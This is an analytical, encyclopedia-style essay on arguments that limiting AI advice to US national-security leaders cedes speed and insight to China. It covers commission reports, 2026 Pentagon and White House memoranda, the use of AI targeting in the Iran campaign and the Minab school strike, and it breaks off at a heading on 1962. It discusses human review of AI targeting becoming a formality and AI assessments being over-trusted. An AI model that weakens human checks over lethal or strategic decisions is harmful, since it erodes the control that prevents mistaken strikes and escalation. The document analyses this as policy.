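# Decision-advantage arguments against limiting AI in national-security decisions

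## What AI advice to national leaders is, and what it means to limit it

Decision-advantage arguments are objections to restricting artificial intelligence in national-security decisions. They share the claim that a state that limits the AI advice its leaders receive loses an advantage in speed and insight to rivals without such limits. In the American debate the rival is nearly always China, and the people who make the claim are mostly members of government commissions, defence officials and defence writers. Their opponents answer that restraint lowers the risk of war, and that saving a few minutes matters less to a president in a crisis than to a crew under fire.

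This dispute is about AI advisers, meaning AI systems, today usually built on language models, that give people assessments, forecasts or options for a national-security decision. Both camps tend to speak of "military AI" as though it were one thing. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that criticism of one kind of system often fails to apply to another, and that regulators should name the system and the use they have in mind.

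### What an AI adviser does

The most basic part of the work is summarising. Decision-support software dates from the 1970s, when it ran on hand-built decision trees. Newer systems learn patterns from data, and language models draft the briefings. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a product from the data company Palantir that combines satellite, radar and ship-tracking data with social media posts and lets users ask questions about the combined data in plain English.

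Estimating an adversary's intentions is more delicate. For the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?*, the author asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to write a memo from the national security adviser to the president on joining an Israeli attack on Iran, using only public material from 26 February 2026 or earlier. In a memo that took about four minutes to produce, Claude gave four scenarios, each with a probability, and stated without qualification that Iran would not wait for the military situation to clarify before closing the Strait of Hormuz.

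AI advice to a national leader is hard to check when it concerns what other people will choose to do. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes predictions based on physical laws, such as where a missile will land, from predictions about human interactions, such as what an enemy government will do next. According to CSET, nobody has accurate models or directly observed data for the second kind, and it regards some of that uncertainty as irreducible.

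An AI adviser can also rank courses of action. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways walk through a targeting case. Analysts ask the system for targets, and it combines intercepted communications, satellite images of concealed vehicles and civilians' posts about unusual military movement. It returns a ranked list, with a confidence level, the sources and an estimate of civilian damage for each entry. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. When new intelligence indicates that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only forces already in position. The system suggests a munition with a larger blast radius and revises its damage estimate, and the commander and a military lawyer weigh the risk of the target escaping against the added harm. For a president's advisers, the equivalent would be a ranked list of responses to a blockade.

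In all these cases the system produces something for a person to read, whereas an autonomous weapon carries out an attack. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines such a weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. However, having a person read the output does not guarantee independent judgment. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that a decision-support system has already shaped the options by the time a person sees them.

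### Three levels of decision, and what the public record shows

Military writers sort decisions into three levels. A unit in combat makes tactical decisions, such as when a crew chooses which incoming drone to shoot at. Operational decisions concern a campaign, such as which targets to strike this week and with which forces. National leaders make strategic decisions in a crisis, such as whether to fight, threaten, bargain or wait.

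The public evidence of AI use gets thinner on the way up. At the tactical level it is plain enough. An interviewee told CBS News that when hundreds of drones and missiles approach Israel within a few hours, no human team can decide in real time which to intercept and with what, and that AI does this work. At the operational level, US Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battle scenarios during the 2026 strikes on Iran, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Olson (2026) cites in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*

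The closest public evidence of AI use at the strategic level comes from the CIA. In April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that no human took part in the writing. Ellis also promised analysts AI "coworkers" that would help draft key judgments, the main conclusions of an intelligence assessment, but said the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts". Since intelligence assessments exist to inform policymakers, a model's wording probably reaches people who advise the president, or soon will. Ellis did not say who read the report or whether it affected any decision.

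The rest consists of proposals and thought experiments. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into the Next National Security Council*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, suggests a language model tuned on the council's records of past debates. An essay in Lawfare imagines John F. Kennedy consulting a purpose-built AI agent during the Cuban missile crisis. President Trump told Time magazine that lethal decisions would stay with a human, and Good Morning America (2026) quotes him as saying of AI, "I wouldn't allow AI to do it." His remark doesn't address what that human may read before deciding. Claims about what AI advice does for presidents, whether favourable or hostile, therefore rely heavily on evidence from lower levels, where the questions and deadlines differ.

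### Decision advantage and stability

Decision advantage means being able to understand a situation and decide on it faster or better than an opponent. Speed and quality can conflict. A staff that skips a review, for example, saves an hour but may lose accuracy. Whether it gains an advantage depends on whether speed or accuracy mattered more for that decision.

Much of the talk about speed comes from the observe-orient-decide-act loop, the American colonel John Boyd's description of decision-making. Each side in a fight observes what is happening, orients itself by fitting the observations into a picture of the situation, decides, acts, and then observes the result. In the usual military reading, the side that completes the loop faster keeps changing the situation before its opponent has finished responding to the last change. Wood and colleagues place decision support in the first three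 steps, where it sorts raw intelligence, assembles the picture, and then generates and ranks the options. The action itself takes as long as before. If ships need eight days to reach their stations, cutting the staff's analysis from six hours to one shortens the whole loop by about 2.5 per cent.

Opponents of unrestricted AI advice borrow their vocabulary from the study of nuclear deterrence. A glossary published by Brookings (2024) defines strategic stability as an impermanent condition in which neither side has a rational incentive to start using military force against the other. American experts wrote that definition for an unofficial dialogue with Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Chinese experts wrote a parallel glossary, so it binds neither government. Crisis stability is a narrower condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first or expects the other to strike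 first. The expectation matters as much as the gain, because even when both governments prefer peace, one may attack if it concludes that the other is about to. An AI adviser that estimates intentions directly affects that expectation, which helps if the estimate is sound and does harm if it is not.

### Bans, conditions and contract terms

A limit is any rule that forbids using an AI adviser for some purpose or sets conditions on that use. Limits differ in how much they restrict and in who imposes them.

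A ban prohibits a use entirely. The Senate Armed Services Committee included one in its draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027, which it finished on 10 June 2026. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft would prohibit AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The draft's prospects in the full Congress were uncertain that summer. What a ban covers depends on its exact wording. The committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed eight days earlier. The quoted words also leave open whether a president may read a model's estimate that an enemy is about to launch and then decide alone.

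A condition allows a use only on certain terms. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which their staffs may use decision support, and that operators train and qualify first. Similarly, Congress's defence law for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A condition that requires a check, such as testing or human review, is a safeguard. Safeguards attract most of the complaints about lost time because checks take time.

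Suppliers can limit the government's use of their AI through contract terms. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic then rejected contract changes that removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and Hegseth designated its products a supply-chain risk. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier's limit lasts only while the government needs that supplier. According to Defense One, Ellis said the CIA "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to constrain it and was looking to buy from several. Neither of Anthropic's two safeguards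 covers advice to leaders, so a supplier could keep both and still sell the White House a model that estimates Chinese intentions.

### What Directive 3000.09 leaves out

When people say the United States already has a policy on military AI, they usually mean Directive 3000.09. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most autonomous weapons also need approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and another senior approval before fielding.

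AI advisers fall almost entirely outside the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, which excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon does mention alerting operators to potential targets and ranking the selected ones, but as functions of a weapon system. Software that does the same ranking on a headquarters computer, attached to no weapon, appears not to be covered. Rosen and Anderson-Samways read the directive that way, and want the Pentagon to extend it to systems that recommend targets or lethal force.

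Trump's June memorandum ordered an update to the 2023 text within 90 days, which put the deadline in early September 2026, so a newer version may have replaced it. Several proposals would widen the policy's scope. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would treat the software-run kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The House Armed Services Committee's draft bill includes a section on updating policy for "Autonomous and Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems", a title broad enough to cover decision support. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends smaller changes, mainly tighter definitions.

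Extending the directive to the kill chain would still leave out most advice to national leaders, since estimating whether Beijing is bluffing, for example, does not involve nominating a target. The directive also binds only the Department of Defense, not the CIA or the National Security Council staff. Rules on such advice would more likely appear in the separate policy on AI in national security systems that the White House ordered in the same memorandum. That memorandum also rescinded the previous administration's National Security Memorandum-25 and its attached guidance.

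### An example rule and two settings

Arguments about limiting AI advice quickly become confused when nobody specifies the limit. Under an invented limit, the example rule, a language model's judgment of an adversary's intentions may not reach the president's advisers until a named analyst has checked it against the sources. This is a modest safeguard because it applies only to judgments about what the adversary wants or plans. The model may still summarise cables, count ships and draft options without that check.

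*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), published in the CIA's own journal, makes the case for singling out that output. It warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. Under the example rule, an analyst who received the memo on Iran would have to find the reports behind the claim that Tehran would not wait. If there were none, the analyst would soften or delete the sentence. The check would carry the analyst's name so that the advisers would know whom to question.

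How much the rule disadvantages leaders depends on the time between the first warning and the last moment when a decision can still change the outcome. In a missile warning, that may be minutes, because the president's advisers must recommend something before the missiles arrive. The example rule doesn't restrict the radar tracks or the missile count, since neither is a language model's judgment of intentions, but it does hold back a judgment such as "this is probably a limited strike meant as a signal". If the analyst cannot finish in time, the advisers decide without that judgment and lose whatever value it would have had.

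The other setting is a Chinese blockade of Taiwan that lasts for weeks. For *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) held a workshop where technology and regional experts considered what an AI adviser to the National Security Council would change in such a blockade. A model might estimate whether Beijing wants to force negotiations or prepare a landing, and an analyst could spend an afternoon checking the estimate without delaying a decision. But some deadlines in a long crisis are short. The workshop's scenario included a fake video of Chinese security forces arresting Taiwan's president, which could put congressional leaders under immediate pressure to seek a tougher American response. Advisers might have only hours to find out whether Beijing had released the video, and why.

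## Stating the decision-advantage claim so that it can be tested

Anyone who opposes the example rule on grounds of decision advantage has to show that waiting for the analyst would put the president's advisers at a disadvantage in a real decision. The official documents behind the objection make a much wider claim about AI and national power as a whole and contain little about advice to leaders. The main ones are a national commission's final report from 2021, a Pentagon strategy memorandum of January 2026 and a presidential memorandum of June 2026.

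### The commission's case for speed and insight

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the defence law for fiscal year 2019. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. According to the *Preface* to NSCAI's report, the commission's 15 members were technologists, business executives, academics and national security professionals, and they reached consensus on the text. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*, a hostile review, acknowledged that the report was getting "close and admiring attention" in high government circles.

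The most quotable statement of the claim is in the executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report*, which says that defending against AI-capable adversaries "operating at machine speeds" without using AI "is an invitation to disaster". The next sentence lists the threats as cyber and disinformation attacks, drone swarms and missiles. Most of these attacks move faster than people can respond. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report*, released in January 2021, said that AI would compress the time for decisions "from minutes to seconds" and that no human operator could defend against machines making thousands of manoeuvres a second. This is a good argument for automating a ship's defences, but it has little bearing on decisions about a blockade that lasts for weeks.

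The commission's argument about insight fits a president's situation better. The draft suggested that the most compelling reason to hurry might be that machine analysis could "connect the dots before the next attack" where human analysts would miss the pattern. NSCAI's *AI and the Future of National Intelligence*, a chapter of the final report, predicts that AI paired with human judgment will produce "tighter and more informed decision cycles" and recommend courses of action. The commissioners wanted agencies to run all available data through AI before analysts reviewed it, then distribute the finished products at machine speed, in formats that other systems could read without human help. The example rule would allow the first step but interrupt distribution whenever a product contained a language model's judgment of an adversary's intentions and was going to the president's advisers.

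In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work quote Henry Kissinger on a dilemma of statecraft: leaders have the most freedom to act when they know least, and have often lost it by the time they know enough. Schmidt and Work use this to argue for early investment in AI, but it applies equally well to a crisis, and the best form of the decision-advantage claim rests on it. Suppose AI advice lets a president understand a Chinese blockade on the second day instead of the fifth. The president can then still make a quiet offer or send an early convoy, options that will be gone by the fifth day. If China's leaders get equally early advice and nobody delays it, an American rule that delays the advice may leave the president reacting to choices Beijing has already made.

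A person can believe this version of the decision-advantage claim and still accept many limits on AI. The commission's draft borrowed a motto from the basketball coach John Wooden, "be quick, but don't hurry", and called for rigorous testing and safeguards because some AI systems were "narrow and brittle". The disagreement is about which limits would reduce decision advantage too much.

Defence writers often put the claim more bluntly. The Washington Times (2026) quotes two of them, Tadross and Jonker, who complain that American staffs spend two years on an operational plan, which events have often overtaken before anyone can use it. In a war with China, they warn, "we may not even have two days". They add that China's military is reorganising around "command brains", tools meant to overwhelm an enemy that lacks AI. Their complaint about planning is plausible, and AI could help. But most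 of this work is done in peacetime, and under the example rule, a model could draft the plans. An analyst would have to check only the passages on what Beijing intends, and could do so long before anyone needed the plan.

An article from the National Defense University (2022) goes further, answering "a resounding 'YES'" to the question of whether AI can be trusted to act. It proposes moving human decisions earlier in Boyd's loop. People would test and authorise AI agents beforehand, and the agents would then act alongside them under human oversight. That could work for missile defence, since a crew can settle its rules of engagement before any missile is launched. But a president who decided beforehand how to respond to a blockade would have to do so without knowing what China had done or why.

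### What the 2026 memoranda order

The Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Department of Defense, issued instructions based on the claim in its AI strategy memorandum of 9 January. Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He told the department's chief digital and AI office to arrange with vendors to have the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. He also gave the department 180 days, until 8 July, to put the "any lawful use" wording into every AI services contract.

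A new Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, may waive any requirement that does not come from statute. The memorandum's list of "blockers" includes test and evaluation, certification, contracting and data sharing. Hegseth wants officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". The board cannot waive the assessment framework that Congress required in the defence law for fiscal year 2026, because that requirement is statutory.

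Hegseth also launched seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, GenAI.mil, is meant to give the department's three million military and civilian personnel direct access to leading American models at all classification levels. Although GenAI.mil is a general office tool, it can affect the advice leaders receive. Once every staff officer has a language model on a classified network, a model's judgment of Chinese intentions can enter a briefing paper through ordinary drafting, even if no one has bought a system for advising leaders. The example rule would then depend on staff marking which sentences came from a model.

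President Trump's memorandum of 5 June extends the policy to the intelligence agencies and the rest of the national security enterprise. In it, the White House blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI while competitors deployed their own "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". The White House wants national security staff to have the most advanced models "without delay", and gave the agencies 120 days to revise their procurement so that they can quickly adopt new models from several vendors.

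The June memorandum also requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. An agency head may grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires them, and must report each exception to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. The memorandum doesn't define what conduct qualifies. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) expects the government to translate the policies into contract requirements, which may clarify this.

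Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the June memorandum as a shift from governance first to adoption first. That is a fair description of its priorities, but the memorandum keeps a good deal of governance. It requires testing, evaluation, validation and verification, and it requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for lawful use. The administration evidently does not think that every check gives China an advantage.

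The orders do change who could impose a lasting rule like the example. A supplier could hardly write it into its terms of use, because contracts must now allow any lawful use, and a supplier that kept trying might also lose its other government work. A Pentagon office could adopt the rule internally, but the Barrier Removal Board could probably waive it. The board could not waive an act of Congress. Nor could it waive a presidential instruction to the CIA or the National Security Council staff, because the board belongs to the Department of War.

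### Three things that all go by the name of speed

The January memorandum's paragraph on speed moves from "learning speed" to adoption rates, then to "deployment velocity" and "operational cycle-time". Such passages treat three kinds of speed as one, though a gain in one may not improve the others. Fielding speed is how fast the government buys AI and puts it to use. Operating speed is how fast forces go from detecting something to acting on it. Deliberation speed is how fast leaders understand a situation and choose what to do.

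The argument about operating speed is concrete. NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* describes how data now passes from a sensor through a series of people to a platform that can shoot, and how AI could automate some of those steps. These documents give no comparable account of a president's deliberations, as their main statements about speed show.

| Statement | Source | What would go faster |
|---|---|---|
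| Latest models in use "within 30 days of public release" | Department of War | Fielding |
| Frontier models available to staff "without delay" | White House | Fielding |
| Technical intelligence turned into weapons "in hours not years" | Department of War | Fielding |
| Finding and hitting targets becomes "faster and more efficient" | NSCAI | Operations |
| Time for decisions shrinks "from minutes to seconds" | NSCAI, draft | Operations, since the examples are cyber attacks, swarms and missiles |
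| "Tighter and more informed decision cycles" | NSCAI | Operations, and perhaps deliberation |
| AI "will impact strategic decision-making" | NSCAI | Possibly deliberation, though the sentence doesn't mention speed |

Only the last two statements come close to describing a president's deliberations. The passage on decision cycles continues with a promise of "rapid counter-actions to adversary actions", which suggests a military headquarters more than the White House. The January memorandum does not address how fast leaders deliberate. The June memorandum's phrase "time-sensitive, and highly-consequential missions" may cover advice to the president, but the memorandum gives no example.

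These distinctions matter because different limits slow different things. Imagine a rule that every new model must undergo 60 days of testing before the National Security Council staff may use it. The rule would miss the Pentagon's 30-day target by a month, so an advocate of fielding speed would have reason to complain. But it would not lengthen decisions in a crisis, because the staff would keep using the model they already had, and an old model answers about as quickly as a new one. The staff would lose whatever the newer model did better. That loss may be considerable when models improve as fast as they do now, but it has to be argued as a loss of insight, not of speed.

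The example rule lets the staff adopt a new model on the day of its release and does not affect targeting, so it reduces neither fielding speed nor operating speed. It can only slow deliberation, and only if the advisers are waiting for the checked judgment before they decide. "Speed wins" refers to a different kind of speed, so quoting it is not an argument against the example rule.

### The claim in five premises

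Put as an argument against a particular limit, the decision-advantage claim needs five premises:

1. AI advice makes decisions faster or better.
2. That gain changes the outcome of the decision at issue.
3. The limit removes much of the gain.
4. The rival will not accept the same limit.
5. What the state loses through the limit is worse than the danger the limit avoids.

The conclusion is that the state should reject the limit. All five premises concern a specific limit and a specific kind of decision, so they may hold for decisions about a missile warning but not about a blockade.

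Limiting AI gives up an advantage only if AI advice makes decisions faster or better. The commission mostly treats this benefit as a property of the technology, saying that a machine that can "perceive, evaluate, and act more quickly and accurately than a human" gives an edge "in any field". This is easy to believe for sorting satellite images, but less obvious for estimating what Xi Jinping will do next week, where a fluent but wrong answer could make the decision worse.

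A real gain may still make no difference to the outcome. Suppose American ships need eight days to reach the Taiwan Strait, and the president can order them to sail before anyone has settled what Beijing wants. Receiving an estimate of Chinese intentions three hours sooner would not get the ships there any earlier. The Nation's review made a similar point in 2021, when it urged members of Congress to ask whether AI would "actually prove the determining factor on future battlefields". For advice to leaders, the question has to be the narrower one of whether the unchecked advice would have led the president to choose differently, or to choose in time to matter.

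Even where AI advice changes outcomes, a limit may leave most of the advice's value intact. The example rule would take away little in a long blockade, but in a missile warning it could remove the whole value of a judgment about intentions. The White House's complaint about "undue bureaucracy" doesn't show how much value a limit removes, because it concerns how slowly agencies adopted AI and identifies no check that delayed a leader's decision. A limit that takes away almost nothing may also achieve nothing, and officials should then drop it because it is ineffective, not because of competition with China.

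The argument also assumes that the rival will refuse the same limit. If China would accept and keep an equivalent rule, and the two governments got about the same value from AI advice, each would give up about the same amount. America's relative advantage (its own gain from AI advice minus China's) would hardly change. The sensible response would then be to propose the rule to Beijing. Even if Beijing refused, the rule could still be worth adopting, because a check that stops an American model's mistake from reaching the president is useful to Americans.

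The fifth premise compares the loss with the danger. In the January memorandum, Hegseth tells the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". He doesn't define "alignment", which normally means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. He applies the claim to all military AI and gives no evidence for it. It may be true of software that routes spare parts but false of software used to warn a president of an attack. The commission itself gave a reason to doubt the claim, because it expected AI to speed up warfare generally, "reducing the time and space available for de-escalatory measures". Some of the danger therefore comes from speed itself.

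In the last comparison, let *G* be the amount by which AI advice raises the chance of ending a crisis acceptably and without war, *r* the share of that improvement that the limit removes, and *D* the amount by which the limit raises the same chance by stopping bad advice. The objection succeeds only when *r* × *G* is greater than *D*. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI advice raises the chance by 4 percentage points and an analyst's check removes a tenth of that improvement, or 0.4 points. If the check also prevents a misreading that would have led to war in one such crisis out of 200, it adds 0.5 points and is worth keeping. If it removed a quarter of the improvement instead, the loss would be a full point and the objection would succeed. Nobody has measured these quantities for a president's decisions, but an advocate who says the loss is too great is making a claim about all of them.

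The conclusion depends on all five premises, so moderate doubts about each add up. Someone who gave every premise an 80 per cent chance of being true, and treated them as independent, should be only about 33 per cent confident that all five are true. The premises are not really independent, so the figure only illustrates why the argument should not be accepted just because each step sounds reasonable. If a premise is false, this objection to the limit fails, but that does not prove the limit is a good one. Other objections remain, such as the possibility that the analyst is no better than the model.

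### The nuclear exception and the rejected ban

NSCAI, which did much to popularise the claim, also recommended a limit. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* called on the United States to declare publicly that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek similar commitments from Russia and China. American policy already required the president's explicit authorisation, so the declaration would have changed little in practice. The commissioners thought it could calm rivals' fears of a sudden AI-enabled strike and encourage them to make the same pledge.

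The commissioners did not make the American declaration conditional on anyone else's. They doubted that Moscow and Beijing would agree, citing reports that Russia had a "dead hand" system for automatic launch and that Chinese participants in unofficial talks had been hesitant. If both refused, the commissioners said, the United States should organise an international pressure campaign against them. They never suggested that Washington should then withdraw its own pledge. They admitted that nobody could verify such promises, but argued that the promises could still be stabilising, because a country that trusts others not to automate nuclear launch has less reason to automate its own. In terms of the five premises, the commission thought the rival might well refuse the limit but still judged the danger greater than the loss.

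The exception covers only the authorisation and does not restrict the advice. According to an endnote, AI "should assist" with early warning, launch detection and combining data from several sensors, partly to eliminate false alarms. Under the commission's recommendation, a president could base the decision on an AI-generated warning of an incoming strike. Estimates of the enemy's intentions are not mentioned.

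In the same chapter the commission rejected a global ban on AI-enabled and autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* notes that this put it at odds with human rights and arms control advocates, who doubt that fully autonomous weapons can comply with the laws of war. The commissioners argued that states had been discussing such weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition, and that verification would require foreign inspectors to examine weapons code at short notice, which no military was likely to permit. They expected that Russian and Chinese commitments "likely would be empty ones", so a treaty would mainly constrain countries that keep their word. It could also divide the United States from allies who signed it and make it harder for their forces to fight together. The commissioners left room for later agreements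 on specific technologies, provided that states could verify them.

People who oppose limits on AI advice sometimes cite these reasons, but the commission was arguing against a treaty on weapons. The example rule applies to one government's own briefing papers. American officials can write their own definition of a "judgment of an adversary's intentions", and an inspector general with the right clearances can find out whether an analyst signed the required check. Agreeing on common definitions, inspecting foreign compliance and guarding against empty promises become problems when Washington asks Beijing to adopt the rule too.

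## Checking whether speed helps in the decision at hand

Anyone weighing a complaint that a limit slows a decision should first find out how much time is available, from the first warning to the last moment when a decision can still matter, and then how long the government takes to decide. Hegseth's claim that "speed wins" includes neither number. If a staff needs ten hours and has eight, saving three hours may change the outcome. If it has four days, the same three hours help only if somebody uses them well.

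The time available varies enormously. A three-week blockade lasts about 120,000 times as long as the warning before a short-range rocket lands.

| Decision | Time | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepting a short-range rocket | About 15 seconds | The rocket lands |
| Responding to a reported nuclear attack | About 6 minutes | Warheads reach American missiles and command posts |
| Striking a mobile missile launcher | Minutes to hours | The launcher fires or drives off |
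| Striking a fixed site | Days or more, with a planning cycle of 72 hours | Often nothing except the commander's own schedule |
| Removing Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962 | 13 days | The missiles become ready to fire, or one side attacks |
| Answering a blockade of Taiwan | Weeks | Shortages on the island, or political pressure at home |

Israeli authorities give the 15-second figure for Sderot, a town beside Gaza. The six minutes come from Ronald Reagan, who complained in his memoir *An American Life* (1990) about having so little time to respond to "a blip on a radar scope". An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, but detecting it, confirming the warning and sending orders use up most of that. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes the 72-hour cycle in which American staffs plan a day of air strikes. That figure measures how long the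 work takes, not how long the target will stay in place.

Speed clearly helps in missile defence. In the 1980s the United States fielded the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems, which could engage incoming missiles automatically once operators switched that mode on. A president with six minutes to respond to a warning would also benefit from software that confirmed it a minute sooner, because that would leave another minute to think. In a blockade, saving an hour matters only when a decision has a short deadline, which happens occasionally.

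### What became faster in the Iran campaign

The best recent evidence that speed helps comes from Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Central Command planned strikes with Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven combined radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications in one picture, identified the unit best placed to hit a target, and proposed a route and a munition. It did the work of eight or nine separate systems. Through Claude, which Palantir's software had included since late 2024, commanders could list targets by type and rank them by importance. After a strike, the system could review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

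Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said in March that AI could turn work that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds". He did not say which tasks he meant or, as DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) notes, name the systems. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) credits Maven and Claude with generating and prioritising roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than double the tempo at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Another popular figure comes from the army's XVIII Airborne Corps, where 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. This is a hundredfold reduction in staff, but it does not show that each target took a hundredth of the time.

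The daily rate of American strikes on Iran fell as the campaign went on. Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026) reports more than 1,000 targets struck on the first day. U.S. Central Command put the total at about 6,000 in its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) and at more than 11,000 in its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026), and the total reached 13,000 after 38 days. That is roughly 420 targets a day for the 12 days after the first, about 310 a day for the next 16, and about 220 a day for the last nine. The software presumably did not get slower, so aircraft, munitions and the supply of worthwhile targets are likelier explanations for the decline. By 11 March President Trump was reportedly saying that there was "practically nothing left to target". The first day's strikes also drew on years of preparation.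 *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, while fixed sites come from lists that Central Command has built up over decades.

By 10 March, Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83 per cent and ballistic missile attacks by 90 per cent, according to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Faster targeting probably contributed, since a crew that finds a launcher before it moves can destroy it. But a very large number of bombs also contributed, and nobody has published a comparison with a slower targeting process, so it is unclear how much the speed helped. The Pentagon told Breaking Defense that peak daily use of generative AI in Maven had risen by 4,425 per cent, but declined to give specific examples of what this use produced in Iran (*‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, 2026).

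Older evidence also suggests that slow targeting is a disadvantage. Beckett, an American air force officer, found that the planned targeting cycle in the campaign against Islamic State was too slow to keep up with even a low-intensity war. It seems fair to accept that speed helps against moving targets, and that it helps somewhat, though less, against bunkers and headquarters buildings.

### Whether human checks keep up

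Critics of the Iran campaign worry that people cannot check targets as fast as software can propose them. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, because AI reduces the time they have to intervene. The witnesses listed in the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a governance institute and a university ethics centre, and none represented Central Command or the Pentagon. The hearing is therefore better evidence of what critics fear than of how reviewers worked during the war.

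To illustrate their worry, suppose 20 reviewers work around the clock, without sleep or other duties, on 1,000 targets in a day. Each target gets less than 29 minutes of one person's attention, which is still enough time to look for a reason to refuse. David Deptula, a retired air force general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. That distinction becomes something of a formality when a reviewer has only two minutes per target, even though a person still gives the approval.

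Testing may be falling behind as well. On 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of approved suppliers of frontier models on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, but Kane and Chaudhry say it did not expand its testing capacity to match.

### What is known about the Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the strike killed at least 175 people, including scores of children. Many people immediately blamed AI.

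The evidence points first to old data. The school occupied a building that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard base. Futurism, citing the New York Times, reports that Central Command officers set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, and that officials called the strike a human error. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, also blame people. They say analysts missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, and either missed public information about the school or failed to enter it in the targeting database. Reviewers would normally have rechecked the target in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike.

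Nobody has established publicly whether an AI tool proposed, ranked or passed over the target. Central Command declined to comment while it investigated. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in an interview reported by The Next Web (2026) that the company does not know exactly how the military used its models. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, a legal analysis, notes that the strike may not have involved the Claude-powered version of Maven. Klare writes that the school was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but Albergotti's sources think the compound came from the list built up over decades. In June, Amnesty International USA complained that the Pentagon had still not released its investigation, and a Senate committee voted to restrict Hegseth's travel money until he released it. Hathaway,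 Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, were still drafting questions about AI targeting for lawmakers to ask in November.

On present evidence, Minab is a poor example of AI moving too fast for people to check its work. The error was probably years old, and the reviewers had a day or two to check. The case also reflects badly on the old way of working, because comparing recent and older images, or simply searching the internet, might have revealed the school, and software can do both for every target on a list. Speed can also support restraint. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that when staffs keep separate spreadsheets, one headquarters may remove a target while another keeps planning to bomb it.

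### Thirteen days in October 1962

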